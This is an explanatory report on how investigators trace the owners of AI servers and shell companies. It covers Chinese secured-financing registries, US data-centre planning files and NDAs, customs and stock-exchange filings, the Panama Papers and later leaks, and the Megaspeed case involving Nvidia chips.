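Company registers and registers of beneficial owners mostly list names and contain almost nothing about what a company has bought. Loan, customs and planning files can include a count of servers, a price or a street address, because lenders and officials need more than a name. A lender has to be able to find and seize the right servers if the borrower stops paying. A customs officer needs to know what is in a crate to tax it, and a planner needs to know the size of a building and how much power and water it will use.

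People who supply details for these records have some reason to get them right, since a borrower who misdescribes the collateral may not get the loan. But they supply only what the lender or official needs, which rarely includes the beneficial owner. An investigator usually has to identify the hardware from one of these records and then look for its owners in a company register.

### Loans secured on equipment

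Before lending against equipment, a bank wants to know whether another lender already has a claim on it. China's central bank has run a single national registry of such claims since January 2021. In a notice about the registry, the Shanghai Municipal Financial Regulatory Bureau (2024) told lenders to search it first, because they bear the risk if someone else has already registered a claim.

Under the People's Bank of China's *动产和权利担保统一登记办法* (2021), the registry covers finance leases as well as loans secured on equipment. In a finance lease, a leasing company buys the servers and the user pays for them over time, so the legal owner is a financier that may have no interest in running them. The registry leaves out pledges of shares, so a search could find a loan secured on a company's chips but not one secured on the company's shares.

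The registry is open to public searches, as the law firm Reed Smith (2021) noted, and a private individual can open an account just for searching, according to the Chongqing government's *Brochure on the Unified Registration of Movables Financing* (2020). Users search by the name of the company that gave the security, so they need to have a company in mind already. Browsing would be impractical because lenders and leasing companies made 42.2 million registrations between January 2021 and June 2025, according to China Daily.

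Nobody checks whether the entries in China's national registry of secured financing are true. Under the State Council's *国务院关于实施动产和权利担保统一登记的决定* (2020), the parties register their own deals and are responsible for the accuracy of what they enter. The legal scholar Gao explains in *统一动产融资登记公示制度的建构* that registries of this type exist to warn other lenders, and that their entries need very little information. American lenders file similar notices with state governments and often describe the collateral only as "all assets", which protects the lender but doesn't show how many chips the borrower has.

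### The servers in Shanghai and Wuhu

In November 2026 Reuters reported on dozens of filings in the Chinese registry involving companies connected to the family and associates of Alice Huang, who formerly controlled Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips on a large scale. The filings, described in The Straits Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed US$270 million in AI servers in China*, covered up to 764 AI servers and modules valued at $270 million, and another $31 million of equipment for linking them together.

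Most of the servers were in five leases that a company called Century Litong took out between May and December 2024. The leases covered up to 512 servers with a declared value of 1.42 billion yuan, or about $200 million according to Hindustan Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms financed $270 million in AI servers*. Four of the five leases placed the equipment at a data centre in Shanghai. The other 252 items were "modules" that Wuhu Century Longteng pledged to Ping An Bank in April 2026 for a $70 million loan. Wuhu Century Longteng developed a data centre about 300 km inland, but the loan documents did not give a location for the modules.

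Some entries were detailed enough to suggest which chips were involved. One described 128 servers with eight graphics processors each, or 1,024 chips, with a total computing power of "989 PFLOPs". That is about 966 teraflops (trillions of calculations a second) per chip, close to the 989 that Nvidia gives for an H100 at a common level of precision. Whoever filled in the form may have copied the figure for one chip and written the wrong unit. Either way, the figure suggests chips of the H100's generation. It doesn't show that they were imported illegally, because the H800, a version that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023, has the same rating.

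Reuters said the records do not establish whether the servers contained prohibited chips, or how and when the equipment entered the country. They also do not identify the users. Century Litong rents servers to customers, and a lender that can repossess the machines does not need to register the customers' names.

The connection to the family comes from company records. Century Litong began in 2023 as a subsidiary of Shanghai Century Longteng, where an investment company linked to Alice Huang's sister, Huang Yu, and husband, Kang Wei, once held shares. But by mid-2024, before most of the period when Century Litong took out the leases, a manufacturer called Lettall Electronic owned all of it. Huang Yu held a majority stake in the Wuhu company until early 2026, and the loan came in April. So "linked to" is accurate, but the published evidence doesn't show that the family controlled these servers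 when the companies pledged or leased them. It doesn't rule this out either, since people can keep control of a company after they stop holding shares in it.

Tencent, the Chinese technology company, is linked to the Shanghai site because it owns about 10% of Century Huatong, the gaming company that developed it. In 2020 Tencent and the district government announced a partnership to develop the centre. Tencent told Reuters that it never owned or operated the project, that others had used its name without permission, and that it never had a commercial relationship with Megaspeed. Reuters found nothing in the records to establish that Tencent bought, rented or operated the servers. Nvidia, Century Litong, Century Huatong and Lettall did not respond, and Reuters could not reach Alice Huang, Huang Yu or Kang. Megaspeed, which the US added to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, has denied wrongdoing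 and said that Alice Huang left in August 2025.

The totals may also count some machines twice. Reuters noted that the dollar figures are the value of assets covered by financing arrangements, which may not be distinct purchases. A company can lease servers and later refinance them, creating two entries for the same machines. The 128 servers described above were worth up to $450,000 each, or $57.6 million together. Another deal, financed by an arm of the state-backed aviation and defence group AVIC, covered 128 servers worth $57 million. These could be two identical orders or one order financed twice, and telling them apart would require something like serial numbers. Even at the upper limit, 512 servers with eight chips each would hold 4,096 chips, far fewer than the million or so H100-equivalents at Abilene.

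The oldest lease dates from May 2024, so anyone with an account and the right company name could probably have found it two and a half years before Reuters published.

### Planning files and anonymous developers

A data centre in the United States needs land, building permits, a power connection and usually a tax break. Each of these leaves a local record, often in the name of an obscure company. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states. In most, local officials had dealt with apparent shell companies and signed non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts that forbid them to reveal what they learn.

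Delaware and Nevada let people form a company without disclosing its owners, as Quartz explains. In Arkansas, two Delaware companies with the same manager, Willowbend Capital and Forgelight Ventures, turned out to be fronts for Google. Buyers usually hide their identity to keep the price of land down. In the 1960s Walt Disney's company used dummy corporations to buy 27,443 acres in Florida at an average of $182 an acre, and nearby prices rose by more than 1,000% once people knew who the buyer was. The risk of higher prices is a reasonable argument for secrecy while a company is buying land, but a weak one once the company owns the site and wants a tax break.

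Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback*, published in April 2026, is a good example of how to identify who is behind a company that hides its owner. J5 LLC, a Delaware company, wanted to build a data centre on about 600 acres in Piqua, Ohio, under the name "Project Klondike". The city commission approved a tax abatement through an emergency resolution in November 2025, before residents knew who was behind the project. Officials had signed an NDA that stopped them from saying.

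But J5 had also registered a branch in Nevada. Its annual filing there listed David Kling as manager and gave the address of a building at Meta's headquarters, 1601 Willow Road in Menlo Park, California. Hunterbrook then found a David Kling in a 2021 filing to the US securities regulator by Facebook, as Meta was then called. He was the company's deputy general counsel and secretary. Meta did not respond to Hunterbrook, but by August the city had confirmed that Meta was the developer, according to K99.1 FM's *Meta revealed as company behind proposed Piqua data center*.

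Hunterbrook also tried a weaker method, which was to look for companies that shared an officer. Pamela Gregorski, a manager at a firm that sets up companies for clients, had signed some of J5's registrations. A database of company records listed her as an officer of 78 companies, six of which had links to data centres. Four of the six were confirmed Meta fronts, one was J5, and the other was Hatchbo LLC, which had agreed to rent 500 megawatts of power equipment.

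Although the city has now confirmed that J5 belongs to Meta, nothing confirms that Hatchbo does, as Hunterbrook rightly said. Company-formation firms have many clients, and Gregorski's other 72 companies had no known connection to data centres. The evidence is stronger for DB Stu LLC, the developer of another Ohio project, because several signs link it to Meta. Gregorski incorporated it on the same day as a confirmed Meta subsidiary, its filings list an intermediary that other Meta companies use, and its NDA is almost identical to J5's.

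Building permits can also identify tenants, whom ownership records normally miss. The data-centre company QTS has 16 buildings on a campus in Henrico County, Virginia, and doesn't disclose who rents them. Cleanview's *The Third-Largest Data Center in America* examined 774 county permits for the roads around the campus and found Meta's name on five of the buildings and Microsoft's on four. The permits indicate that the two companies are tenants, but a cloud company like Microsoft may be renting the chips inside to somebody else.

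Planning files can also help measure compute. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* uses regulatory filings and land-use maps, alongside satellite images and a model of the cooling equipment, to estimate about 536,000 H100-equivalents at a site in New Albany, Ohio.

A permit shows what somebody planned to build, which may be very different from what they built. In 2025 Bloomberg reviewed investment approvals, tenders and company filings in western China and found plans for about 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, mostly at a single compound in Xinjiang. According to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025), US officials believed that only about 25,000 restricted chips had reached China, and people who knew the smuggling trade doubted that it could supply 115,000. Local governments had approved 39 projects in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai in one quarter, but by June 2025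 at least seven were under construction or had won contracts for AI computing.

Researchers who don't go through local files may not find an operator's name. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, compiled a list of 775 data-centre projects outside the US from news stories, government announcements and industry reports. They could not identify an operator for 53% of them, or for 48% of those reported to involve AI. Many of these operators are probably not hiding. The projects with no identified operator made up only 36% of the total investment, so many of them seem to be smaller projects, which attract less press.

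### Non-disclosure agreements

An NDA with a local government can close the planning file itself. Quartz describes one in West Memphis, Arkansas, that obliged the city to claim every available exemption from the freedom-of-information law. In Virginia, the sociologist Eric Bonds and a colleague found NDAs in at least 25 of 31 data-centre projects, according to WLRN's *NDAs are hiding data center deals, drawing ire from locals* (2026). (Quartz gives the same numbers but counts localities.)

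The NDAs can themselves be public records. Reporters in Louisiana used records requests to obtain at least 54 that elected officials had signed for projects of various kinds. Five state senators had signed NDAs about a $3.6 billion data centre that Applied Digital was developing, known as "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel". A court can overrule officials who refuse a request. Boondoggle's *Amazon's Secret Data Center Dealings* recounts how a judge made Frederick County, Maryland, hand over its communications with Amazon after a local preservation group sued.

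Microsoft gave up NDAs with local governments in March 2026, after a backlash in Wisconsin and elsewhere. In *Putting communities first*, it promised to end its existing agreements too, though it will still try to keep trade secrets in its permit applications from being disclosed. It is also keeping NDAs for private land purchases, according to a LinkedIn post by the head of its infrastructure legal team, quoted in GeekWire. The buyer's name may therefore stay secret until the company approaches the local government.

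Amazon followed in October, but only for new agreements, and it did not answer a question about contractors who negotiate for it, according to *Amazon dejará de usar acuerdos de confidencialidad con gobiernos locales* (Infobae, 2026). This is a large gap, because in Wharton County, Texas, an official's NDA about an Amazon project was with a contractor. OpenAI made a similar pledge in November, yet one of its Wisconsin projects still depends on two NDAs that its partners signed (Saxena, 2026, *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*). Pennsylvania's governor has gone further and banned NDAs on data centres at the agencies he oversees, whichever company asks for them.

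Without such a rule, residents may have to wait for the developer to identify itself. In Mason County, Kentucky, three men offered a doctor $10 million for a 250-acre farm and would reveal more about the buyer only if he signed an NDA. NBC News covered the case in October 2025. The public learned a year later that Meta was behind the project (Niemeyer 2026, *Meta revealed as company behind controversial Mason County hyperscale data center*).

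### Shipment records

A customs declaration typically lists the sender, recipient, product code, quantity and declared value, and sometimes a model number. Some countries release this information or let commercial databases sell it. An investigator can search for a company or product, then check whether the unit price is plausible, since a server declared at $300,000 is unlikely to be an ordinary office machine.

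Many mistakes in reading customs records come from product codes. In the international system, heading 8471 covers computers, including both laptops and AI servers, while 8542 covers bare chips and 8473 covers many computer parts. Searching only for chips therefore misses those that arrive inside servers, but counting everything under 8471 includes a lot of laptops.

Customs data can also include the same shipment more than once. If a server goes from Taiwan to Singapore and on to Malaysia, the three countries may record two exports and two imports of the same machine. The named recipient may be a freight company or a distributor. The US releases manifest data for ships but not for aircraft, which often carry valuable electronics. Even a perfect record shows only that a shipment reached a recipient, who may then have resold the contents.

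### Stock-exchange filings and court files

Listed companies have to tell investors about large contracts, debts and guarantees. Lettall's disclosures helped Reuters because they included guarantees for Century Litong's leases and named the Shanghai centre as a place where it rented out servers. A filing can also expose a customer that has no reporting duty of its own. Hatchbo's deal, for example, is public because its power equipment supplier is listed.

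Investors need to know how much a contract is worth, but companies can often leave out the customer's name. The Japanese company Datasection announced that it would pay $272 million for 5,000 Nvidia B200 chips for a site near Osaka, and referred to the user only as a "major customer". ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300* reports that people familiar with the deal told the Financial Times the customer was Tencent. The parties said they were complying with the law. Datasection had also signed a $406 million contract to supply computing power from the same site. Adding the two sums would be misleading, because the first is the cost of the chips and the second is income from renting them out.

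Court files can be more revealing, because a judge can order people to produce contracts, emails and invoices that they would not otherwise publish, or can unseal a company's list of shareholders. But a complaint or an indictment contains one side's allegations, and many cases settle before anyone tests them. The parties can also ask the judge to seal the most useful documents.

Similar company names can mislead an investigator in any of these records. Century Litong, Century Huatong, Shanghai Century Longteng and Wuhu Century Longteng are four different companies with different owners at different times, and a translated document may shorten or respell any of their names. Each Chinese company has a unique 18-character registration code, which is much safer to match.

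## How a leaked archive leads to a named owner

A search of public records often ends at a shell company, which has little or no business of its own. The firm that set up the company usually knows more about the owner, because it has to know whom to bill and whose instructions to follow. Its files may include passport copies, emails and agreements with nominees.

The best-known leak from such a firm is the Panama Papers, about 11.5 million files from the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca. The German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung obtained them and shared them with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), which coordinates investigations by reporters in many countries. According to ICIJ's *The Panama Papers*, the files cover more than 214,000 offshore entities, mostly companies registered in places where their owners do little business, such as the British Virgin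 Islands. Without the leak, an investigator would have had to look up each entity separately, mostly in registers that don't publish owners.

An archive like this covers only one firm's clients. Someone who used a competitor will not be in it, so a search that finds nothing is very weak evidence that a person has no offshore company.

### Getting the files and checking that they are real

Early in 2015, an anonymous "John Doe" messaged Bastian Obermayer, a reporter at Süddeutsche Zeitung, offering data. ICIJ's *The story that rocked the world* reports that the source insisted on encrypted messages and refused to meet because exposure would endanger their life. The newspaper's own account, reposted in Artepolítica's *About the Panama Papers*, adds that the source wanted no payment. In the exchange Worldcrunch published, the source left the choice of stories to the newspaper.

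These conditions protected the source but made it hard for the reporters to find out who the source was or how they got the files. The reporters could still test the files against about a million Mossack Fonseca documents that ICIJ and Obermayer already had from an earlier source. ICIJ's director, Gerard Ryle, flew to Munich to help compare the two sets. They matched, but few leaks come with an older one to check against.

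A match of this kind shows that the documents came from the firm, but what the firm wrote in them may be false. Finnish reporters found that Mossack Fonseca and the bank Nordea had backdated documents and registered dead people as company directors, according to ICIJ's *Global headlines and a public reckoning*.

The project also nearly lost partners because editors thought the story had already been covered. Some at The Guardian objected that ICIJ had already done the definitive stories on tax havens, though the newspaper joined. An American broadcaster was still unimpressed about two months before publication, although the team had by then traced $2 billion to offshore accounts connected to Russian President Vladimir Putin.

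### Making 2.6 terabytes searchable

The Panama Papers files arrived in instalments. They included nearly five million emails, three million database files, two million PDFs and one million images, according to ITPro's *How big data analytics helped decode the Panama Papers*. Search engines can't search the text in a scanned page until it has been converted, so a small team ran text-recognition software on 30 to 40 rented servers at once and indexed the resulting text, as ICIJ's data editor, Mar Cabra, explained in OpenNews' *The People and Tech Behind the Panama Papers*. Reporters could then log in from anywhere, filter the files by year or type, and search for patterns such as the digits of a passport number.

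The index covers about 99% of the data. If it covers the same share of the files, it leaves out roughly 115,000 of them. A misread letter could also hide a name on any scanned page in the index.

The firm's internal database was harder to use because it didn't arrive in its original form. Two programmers used codes in the documents to match people to companies. They rebuilt the database as a graph, where each person, company or address is a point and each relationship, such as shareholder or director, is a line. A reporter could click on a person to see their companies, or search for everyone within two steps of them. A mistake in the rebuilding could link someone to the wrong company, so reporters still needed to check the links against the underlying documents.

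### From a matching name to an owner

Reporters could upload a list of names, such as the politicians of one country, and get back those that appeared in the files. The search also matched names in reverse order or with extra words in between, so "Mar Cabra" would also find "Cabra, Mar". Looser matching finds more of the right people, but also more unrelated people with the same names.

Reporters still overlooked people in the files. Three journalists at The Indian Express had worked on them for eight months when, days before publication, a colleague in Pakistan flagged the Indian actress Aishwarya Rai on ICIJ's internal message board, according to ICIJ's *Cracking the veil of secrecy*. The files listed Rai as a director of a company in the British Virgin Islands. Her media adviser called the information false, and the Indian authorities later opened a civil investigation.

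The next step is to check the match against public records. ICIJ's staff found Iceland's prime minister, Sigmundur Davíð Gunnlaugsson, in the files early on. The leak revealed Wintris, a British Virgin Islands company he had co-owned. The Icelandic journalist Johannes Kr. Kristjansson then went through thousands of bankruptcy records, along with parliamentary and company records. Gunnlaugsson had not declared Wintris when he entered parliament in 2009, and it took these Icelandic records to show that he should have. Later that year he sold his half to his wife for one dollar.

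Owners who use nominees are harder to identify. The files named Leticia Montoya as a director of thousands of companies. Frederik Obermaier, Obermayer's colleague, traced her to a tiny house in a poor area outside Panama City, and she told him by phone that she didn't know what the companies did or who owned them. Mossack Fonseca also had a "nominee beneficial owner" system, in which a stand-in took the real owner's place. A reporter who published the owner's name from such a file would have accused the wrong person. The real client's name would more likely be in the emails or the private agreements, so it helps to have the whole archive and not only the database.

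### Asking for comment and publishing together

Reporters then put their findings to the people they intended to name, which can reveal a mistake or an innocent explanation. But a denial can be false. The Slovenian boxer Dejan Zavec at first denied owning a company in Anguilla, and later acknowledged that he had founded it and not reported it to the tax authorities.

A request for comment also warns the subject. ICIJ normally allows several weeks for a reply, but it wrote to Putin only a week before publication because its Russian partners wanted time to leave the country. The Kremlin responded with a press conference about a coming "information attack", the first public mention of a project that more than 370 journalists had kept secret. The press conference seems to have done no harm, and Ryle thought it built interest. A less prominent owner could have used the week to move assets or destroy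 papers.

More than 100 news organisations published from 3 April 2016, and all had signed an agreement to publish at the same time. Silencing any one of them would therefore have achieved little. ICIJ also kept the files on its own platform and gave its partners only a login. When Finland's tax authority threatened to raid reporters at the public broadcaster Yle, the reporters had no copies for it to seize.

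### Later leaks and the public database

Later archives came from a wider range of sources. The table includes one large leak that was not an ICIJ project.

| Leak | Where the files came from | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Offshore Leaks (2013) | Two company-formation firms | 2.5 million |
| Panama Papers (2016) | One law firm | 11.5 million |
| Paradise Papers (2017) | Offshore firms and registries, covering 19 jurisdictions | 13.4 million |
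| Pandora Papers (2021) | 14 offshore service firms | 11.9 million |
| China Capital (2026) | The London units of the Chinese bank ICBC | 4.8 million |
| Inside Deutsche Bank (2026; not ICIJ) | One bank | Over 15 million |

The Pandora Papers were about the same size as the Panama Papers but came from 14 providers, according to ICIJ's *Corruption report doesn't let clean countries off the hook*. This should have made them less dependent on one firm's clients, but only somewhat, because half the files came from two of the firms, Trident Trust (3.76 million) and Panama's Alcogal (2.19 million), according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. More than 600 journalists spent two years on the files, Infosecurity Magazine's *Pandora Spills Secrets of Super Rich* reported. They found, among other things, that King Abdullah II of Jordan had secretly bought 14 luxury homes for $106 million. The Paradise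 Papers exposed Russian state money behind investments in Twitter and Facebook.

Anyone can search part of this material in ICIJ's Offshore Leaks Database. It opened in June 2013 with records from the first leak, which came from Portcullis TrustNet and Commonwealth Trust, according to Private Banker International. ICIJ then added names connected to more than 200,000 companies from the Panama Papers. The database lists companies, shareholders, directors, intermediaries and addresses, but ICIJ held back the emails and contracts, so a user can see that a person is linked to a company but not what the company did.

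Each set of records also stops at a fixed date. A company formed last year to buy AI chips will not be in the Panama data, though its director or formation agent might be. Owning an offshore company is often legal, and a match could always be a namesake, so each one needs the same checks the reporters made.

### The money recovered

ICIJ attributes at least $1.3 billion in recovered taxes and fines directly to the Panama Papers. That includes more than $237 million in Sweden, over $208 million in France and $175.3 million in Spain, which together make up nearly half the total. The total is probably too low, because the US never supplied a figure, some other countries don't record which leak led to a payment, and ICIJ used the lower number when an authority gave a range. But nobody has established how much of the money tax inspectors would have found without the leak, so the total doesn't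 quite measure what the leak achieved.

A higher figure of about $2 billion also circulates, which most likely combines money recovered after several leaks. ICIJ lists about $431 million that France and Belgium recovered after Swiss Leaks, an investigation of files from the bank HSBC, another $76.4 million from the Paradise and Pandora Papers, and $30.3 million that Mexico collected after Bahamas Leaks. Adding these to the $1.3 billion gives about $1.84 billion. This total is a reconstruction from ICIJ's numbers, and whoever first gave the higher figure may have calculated it differently.

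Totals are also larger when they include money that authorities have identified but not collected. ICIJ reported in April 2026 that investigators in India had linked about $1.4 billion in undisclosed offshore investments to the Panama Papers. As of 2025, India said it had collected $17.4 million in tax.

### Prosecutions and acquittals

The criminal cases have had less success. In June 2024 a court in Panama acquitted 28 people of money laundering, including the firm's co-founder Jürgen Mossack. Panamá América's *Justicia panameña confirma absolución en caso 'Panama Papers' y Lava Jato* (2026) reports that an appeal court upheld the verdict in full in August 2026. One reason for the acquittals was that experts could not guarantee that officials had followed the rules for preserving computer evidence seized in a raid on the firm's offices, according to Newsroom Panama's *The Closure of the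 Lava Jato and Panama Papers Cases* (2026). The judges also found no proof that the founders knew they were receiving the proceeds of corruption in Brazil, and held that trading in companies is not itself a crime.

The acquittals therefore don't suggest that the leaked files were false. A conviction requires properly preserved evidence and proof of what the accused knew, and a newspaper story can be convincing without either.

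German prosecutors had more success with a narrower charge. In 2026 a Cologne court gave Christoph Zollinger, a former co-owner of the firm, a suspended sentence of one year and nine months and ordered him to pay €100,000, according to taz's *10 Jahre nach Panama Papers*. He had admitted helping clients evade about €13 million in tax through 50 companies. The broadcaster ZDF reported that the clients have since repaid the money and that the court dropped a charge of forming a criminal organisation. Mossack is still wanted internationally but lives in Panama, according to Obermaier's *Teilgeständnis in Panama-Papers-Prozess*.

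Political consequences came much faster. Gunnlaugsson announced within 48 hours that he would step down. Pakistan's Supreme Court removed Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif in 2017, although a 2023 decision overturned the ruling against him, according to Transparency International.

The leak has also helped to recover a painting. In April 2026 ICIJ reported that a judge had ordered the return of a $25 million Modigliani, looted by the Nazis, to a Jewish art dealer's heirs, a decade after secret financial documents exposed its owner. A shell company can also hold AI chips, but they lose value much faster than a painting like this, and a ten-year court case would outlast their useful life.

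### Archives, insiders and official briefings

A "leak" can be a bulk archive covering many clients, an insider's report on one company, or a briefing officials give to a newspaper. Outsiders can check some of these kinds much better than others.

A bulk archive is the easiest kind of leak to check. Thousands of people wrote the documents over many years, so reporters can compare an email with an invoice, and both with a public register. Forging a whole archive consistently would be extremely difficult, but someone could more easily slip a few false documents into a genuine one, so reporters have to check each important document separately.

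The source of a bulk archive has some influence over the story, because they choose which firm to expose and could leave files out. They may also have political aims. OCCRP's *Panama Papers Whistleblower Speaks Out* (2022) reported that John Doe, the source of the Panama Papers, had come forward again to warn that offshore companies were helping Russia's war effort. But a source can hardly plan what hundreds of reporters will find in 11.5 million files.

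An insider's leak from one company can be just as large. Two whistleblowers copied the Deutsche Bank files and gave them to two journalists and to US and British authorities, according to Malaysiakini's *Inside Deutsche Bank*. Reporters can check such documents against each other, but the documents all come from one institution, and the insider may have chosen them to support an accusation. A significant part of the Deutsche Bank material came from the bank's internal investigations, according to Dnews' *Deutsche Bank*. That part probably shows more misconduct than a random sample of the bank's business would.

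The whistleblowers may also qualify for a US government reward if the authorities act on the files. The journalists did not pay them, and the whistleblowers set no conditions on the reporting. Blick's *Fuites sur Deutsche Bank* (2026) argues that rewards and American funding for investigative groups may help explain why large leaks keep hitting European banks and not JPMorgan or Barclays. The pattern deserves attention, but rewards seem a poor explanation for it, since American programmes also pay for reports about American banks. A biased choice of targets would make the documents a bad guide to which banks behave worst, but it would not make them false.

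Official briefings are the hardest to check, because the reader usually sees no document. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that the British government had considered destroying a London data centre because of its Chinese owners, according to BeBeez's *Bloomberg claims UK gov't considered destroying London data center with Chinese owners* (2025). Such stories usually depend on current or former officials. UK-China Transparency's *Global Switch* describes the group's attempt, as outsiders, to identify the site. The group found only a few likely candidates, chief among them the data-centre operator Global Switch. It could not tell from the company's government contracts whether the company had hosted sensitive data, because the government may use a data centre through a cloud provider or another supplier.

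Officials may know things that outsiders can't find out, and they may be right, but they also have policies to defend. For example, US officials' low estimate of the number of restricted Nvidia chips in China made export controls look fairly effective, and nobody outside government could examine the evidence. A briefing is most useful when it gives reporters a company name or address to look up.

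### What an equivalent archive for AI compute might contain

No archive on the scale of the Panama Papers seems to have leaked from the AI hardware trade, so any account of what one would contain is inference. The closest equivalents to Mossack Fonseca would be firms that serve many owners of compute and have to keep records about them, such as server resellers, data-centre lawyers and lenders.

A reseller's files would probably be the best source on the chips themselves, since they should include models, quantities, prices, delivery addresses and perhaps serial numbers. But the reseller may know only the company that placed the order, and a buyer evading export controls has a strong reason to lie about where the servers are going.

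The files of a lawyer who sets up data-centre projects would have better information on the people involved. They might include the agreements between partners, the side letters that give an investor a veto, and the names behind companies like "Abilene DC 1, LLC". They would contain less about which chips are in the building, and almost nothing about who rents them.

A lender has reason to record both the borrower's owners and the equipment. The ICBC leak gives some idea of what those records contain. ICBC's London branch lent to the Russian mining company Nornickel, in which the oligarch Oleg Deripaska indirectly owned 13%. After the US sanctioned Deripaska, a compliance employee objected. The bank made an exception to its own policy because he was a minority owner and did not appear to control daily operations, according to Realtid's *ICBC i London gör undantag från sin egen policy*. An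 investigator would learn from such a file who held the stake, how much control the bank believed he had, and why it made the exception.

Loans to data-centre investors can create the same kind of record. AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese lending abroad, describes a loan to buy 24.99% of Global Switch. Its entry identifies the lead investor as the Hong Kong arm of the steelmaker Jiangsu Shagang and lists a 4.1% personal stake held by the telecoms entrepreneur Li Qiang. The buyers pledged the Global Switch shares and the shares of the company that held them. The 24.99% stake is just below the usual 25% threshold, but a lender would still want to know who was behind it.

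Any of these archives would probably expose far fewer owners than the Panama Papers did, because far fewer people buy AI servers in bulk than buy shell companies. Still, a few hundred customers could account for a lot of compute. The small number of customers would also make leaking riskier, since an employer could more easily work out who had access to the files. As with Mossack Fonseca, which owners were missing would depend on whom the firm served. An owner who paid cash would appear in the reseller's records but not in any lender's.

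## Hidden and overlooked owners of Nvidia chips: Megaspeed, Aivres and RiCloud

The closest thing so far to a leaked archive about AI compute is a set of 110 internal contract approvals from Megaspeed, the Singapore compute provider that Alice Huang used to control. Reuters reported on them in December 2026, after company registers, customs records and officials had made most of the case public, so it is fairly easy to see what each kind of record contributed. Two California companies, Aivres and RiCloud AI, are a useful comparison because hardly anyone looked up their Chinese parent companies, even though the information was public.

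### A gaming company with a new name and new owners

Megaspeed started in September 2015 as 7Road International, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Its parent, 7Road Holdings, was a Chinese gaming group listed in Hong Kong. In 2019 the group agreed to pay 1 billion yuan for a gaming business that belonged to Alice Huang and her company Maple Vale. In March 2023 it sold 7Road International, its Singapore subsidiary, and corporate records cited in The Straits Times' *Alice Huang’s other business* identify the new shareholder as Huang Le Limited, a company in the British Virgin Islands. The British Virgin Islands register doesn't publish owners, but Huang Le is Alice Huang's Chinese name. She joined 7Road International's board on 6 March, and the company became Megaspeed International the next day.

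In November 2023 the shares were transferred again, to Swiftdata, a new Singapore company wholly owned by a Singaporean, Tan Yong Pong. Tan had become a director of Swiftdata on 31 October and joined Megaspeed's board less than two weeks later, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). Huang left the board the same month. Anyone who looked up Megaspeed's shareholders in 2024 would have found a Singapore company with a Singaporean owner, and would have had to check older entries to find Huang.

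Huang was still running the company. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs has said she remained chief executive, chairperson and one of the key controllers, and Megaspeed says she left only on 30 August 2025. This is good evidence that she controlled the company, but it doesn't show that she secretly owned the shares. Nobody has published an agreement that makes Tan her nominee, and he may be the real owner. Singapore's register of controllers, which the public can't search, would have been the right place to record her role.

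One oddity in the public files was that Swiftdata moved its registered address in April 2026 to a unit where an interior design firm had worked for more than four years. The firm's co-founder said he did not know Swiftdata or Megaspeed, according to The Straits Times' *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*. The likely explanation is that all three companies had the same company secretary.

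Megaspeed's borrowed address mattered more than it would have for most small companies because its total assets had grown from $32.9 million in 2023 to almost $3 billion in 2024. Its liabilities had grown from $22.9 million to almost $3 billion over the same period, so other people's money had paid for nearly everything it had. Its creditors and customers were therefore at least as interesting as its shareholder.

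### The Alibaba subsidiary with a claim on the equipment

One creditor belonged to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. On 18 June 2024 Megaspeed's Malaysian company, Speedmatrix, gave Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company, a security interest in some of its assets. Malaysian corporate records still showed the agreement as active on 11 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026). It covers specified IT and network equipment, intellectual property and related rights. (The Financial Times reported that Speedmatrix had pledged its entire business, which is broader than these records indicate.)

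Apex's Singapore filings list Cloud Intelligence (Cayman) Holding as its immediate parent and Alibaba Group Holding as its ultimate parent, though Alibaba doesn't appear in Apex's name. Finding the link took one search in Malaysia and another in Singapore.

Culper Research, a US short-seller, drew attention to the link in May 2026. It also alleged that Alibaba may have sent billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's chips. A Malaysian company's loan records confirm the link but not the amount. Culper stood to gain if Nvidia's shares fell, which is a reason to be careful with its estimates, though it is probably also why Culper read the loan records.

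The agreement doesn't make Alibaba an owner of Megaspeed. Apex could claim the assets only if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. Apex may also have been more of a customer than a lender, since Reuters reported that it paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in Southeast Asia. A customer prepaying that much would reasonably want a claim on the machines.

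### Inspections in Malaysia and Singapore

The US Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024, after it detected suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted chips, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments on 16 November 2026. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises the statement. Several news reports date the inquiry to late 2024, but it was probably under way by September, when a US export-control official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia.

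The New York Times revealed that visit a year later. According to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of the newspaper's report, the official found Nvidia products still in their boxes, and US officials worried that somebody might ship them elsewhere after the inspection. They suspected that some chips had already gone to China but had no conclusive evidence. The boxes could have an innocent explanation, because a company may take delivery of servers before its building is ready. A photograph in The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* shows construction workers at the technology park where the visit took place.

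Singapore's police and customs began their own investigation in February 2025, apparently because of an anonymous tip-off. In March, the home affairs minister said an anonymous tip-off had led to raids on 22 locations in a case about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. He didn't mention Megaspeed, but the ministry later said the investigation that included Megaspeed started in the same month, February, and concerned the same route.

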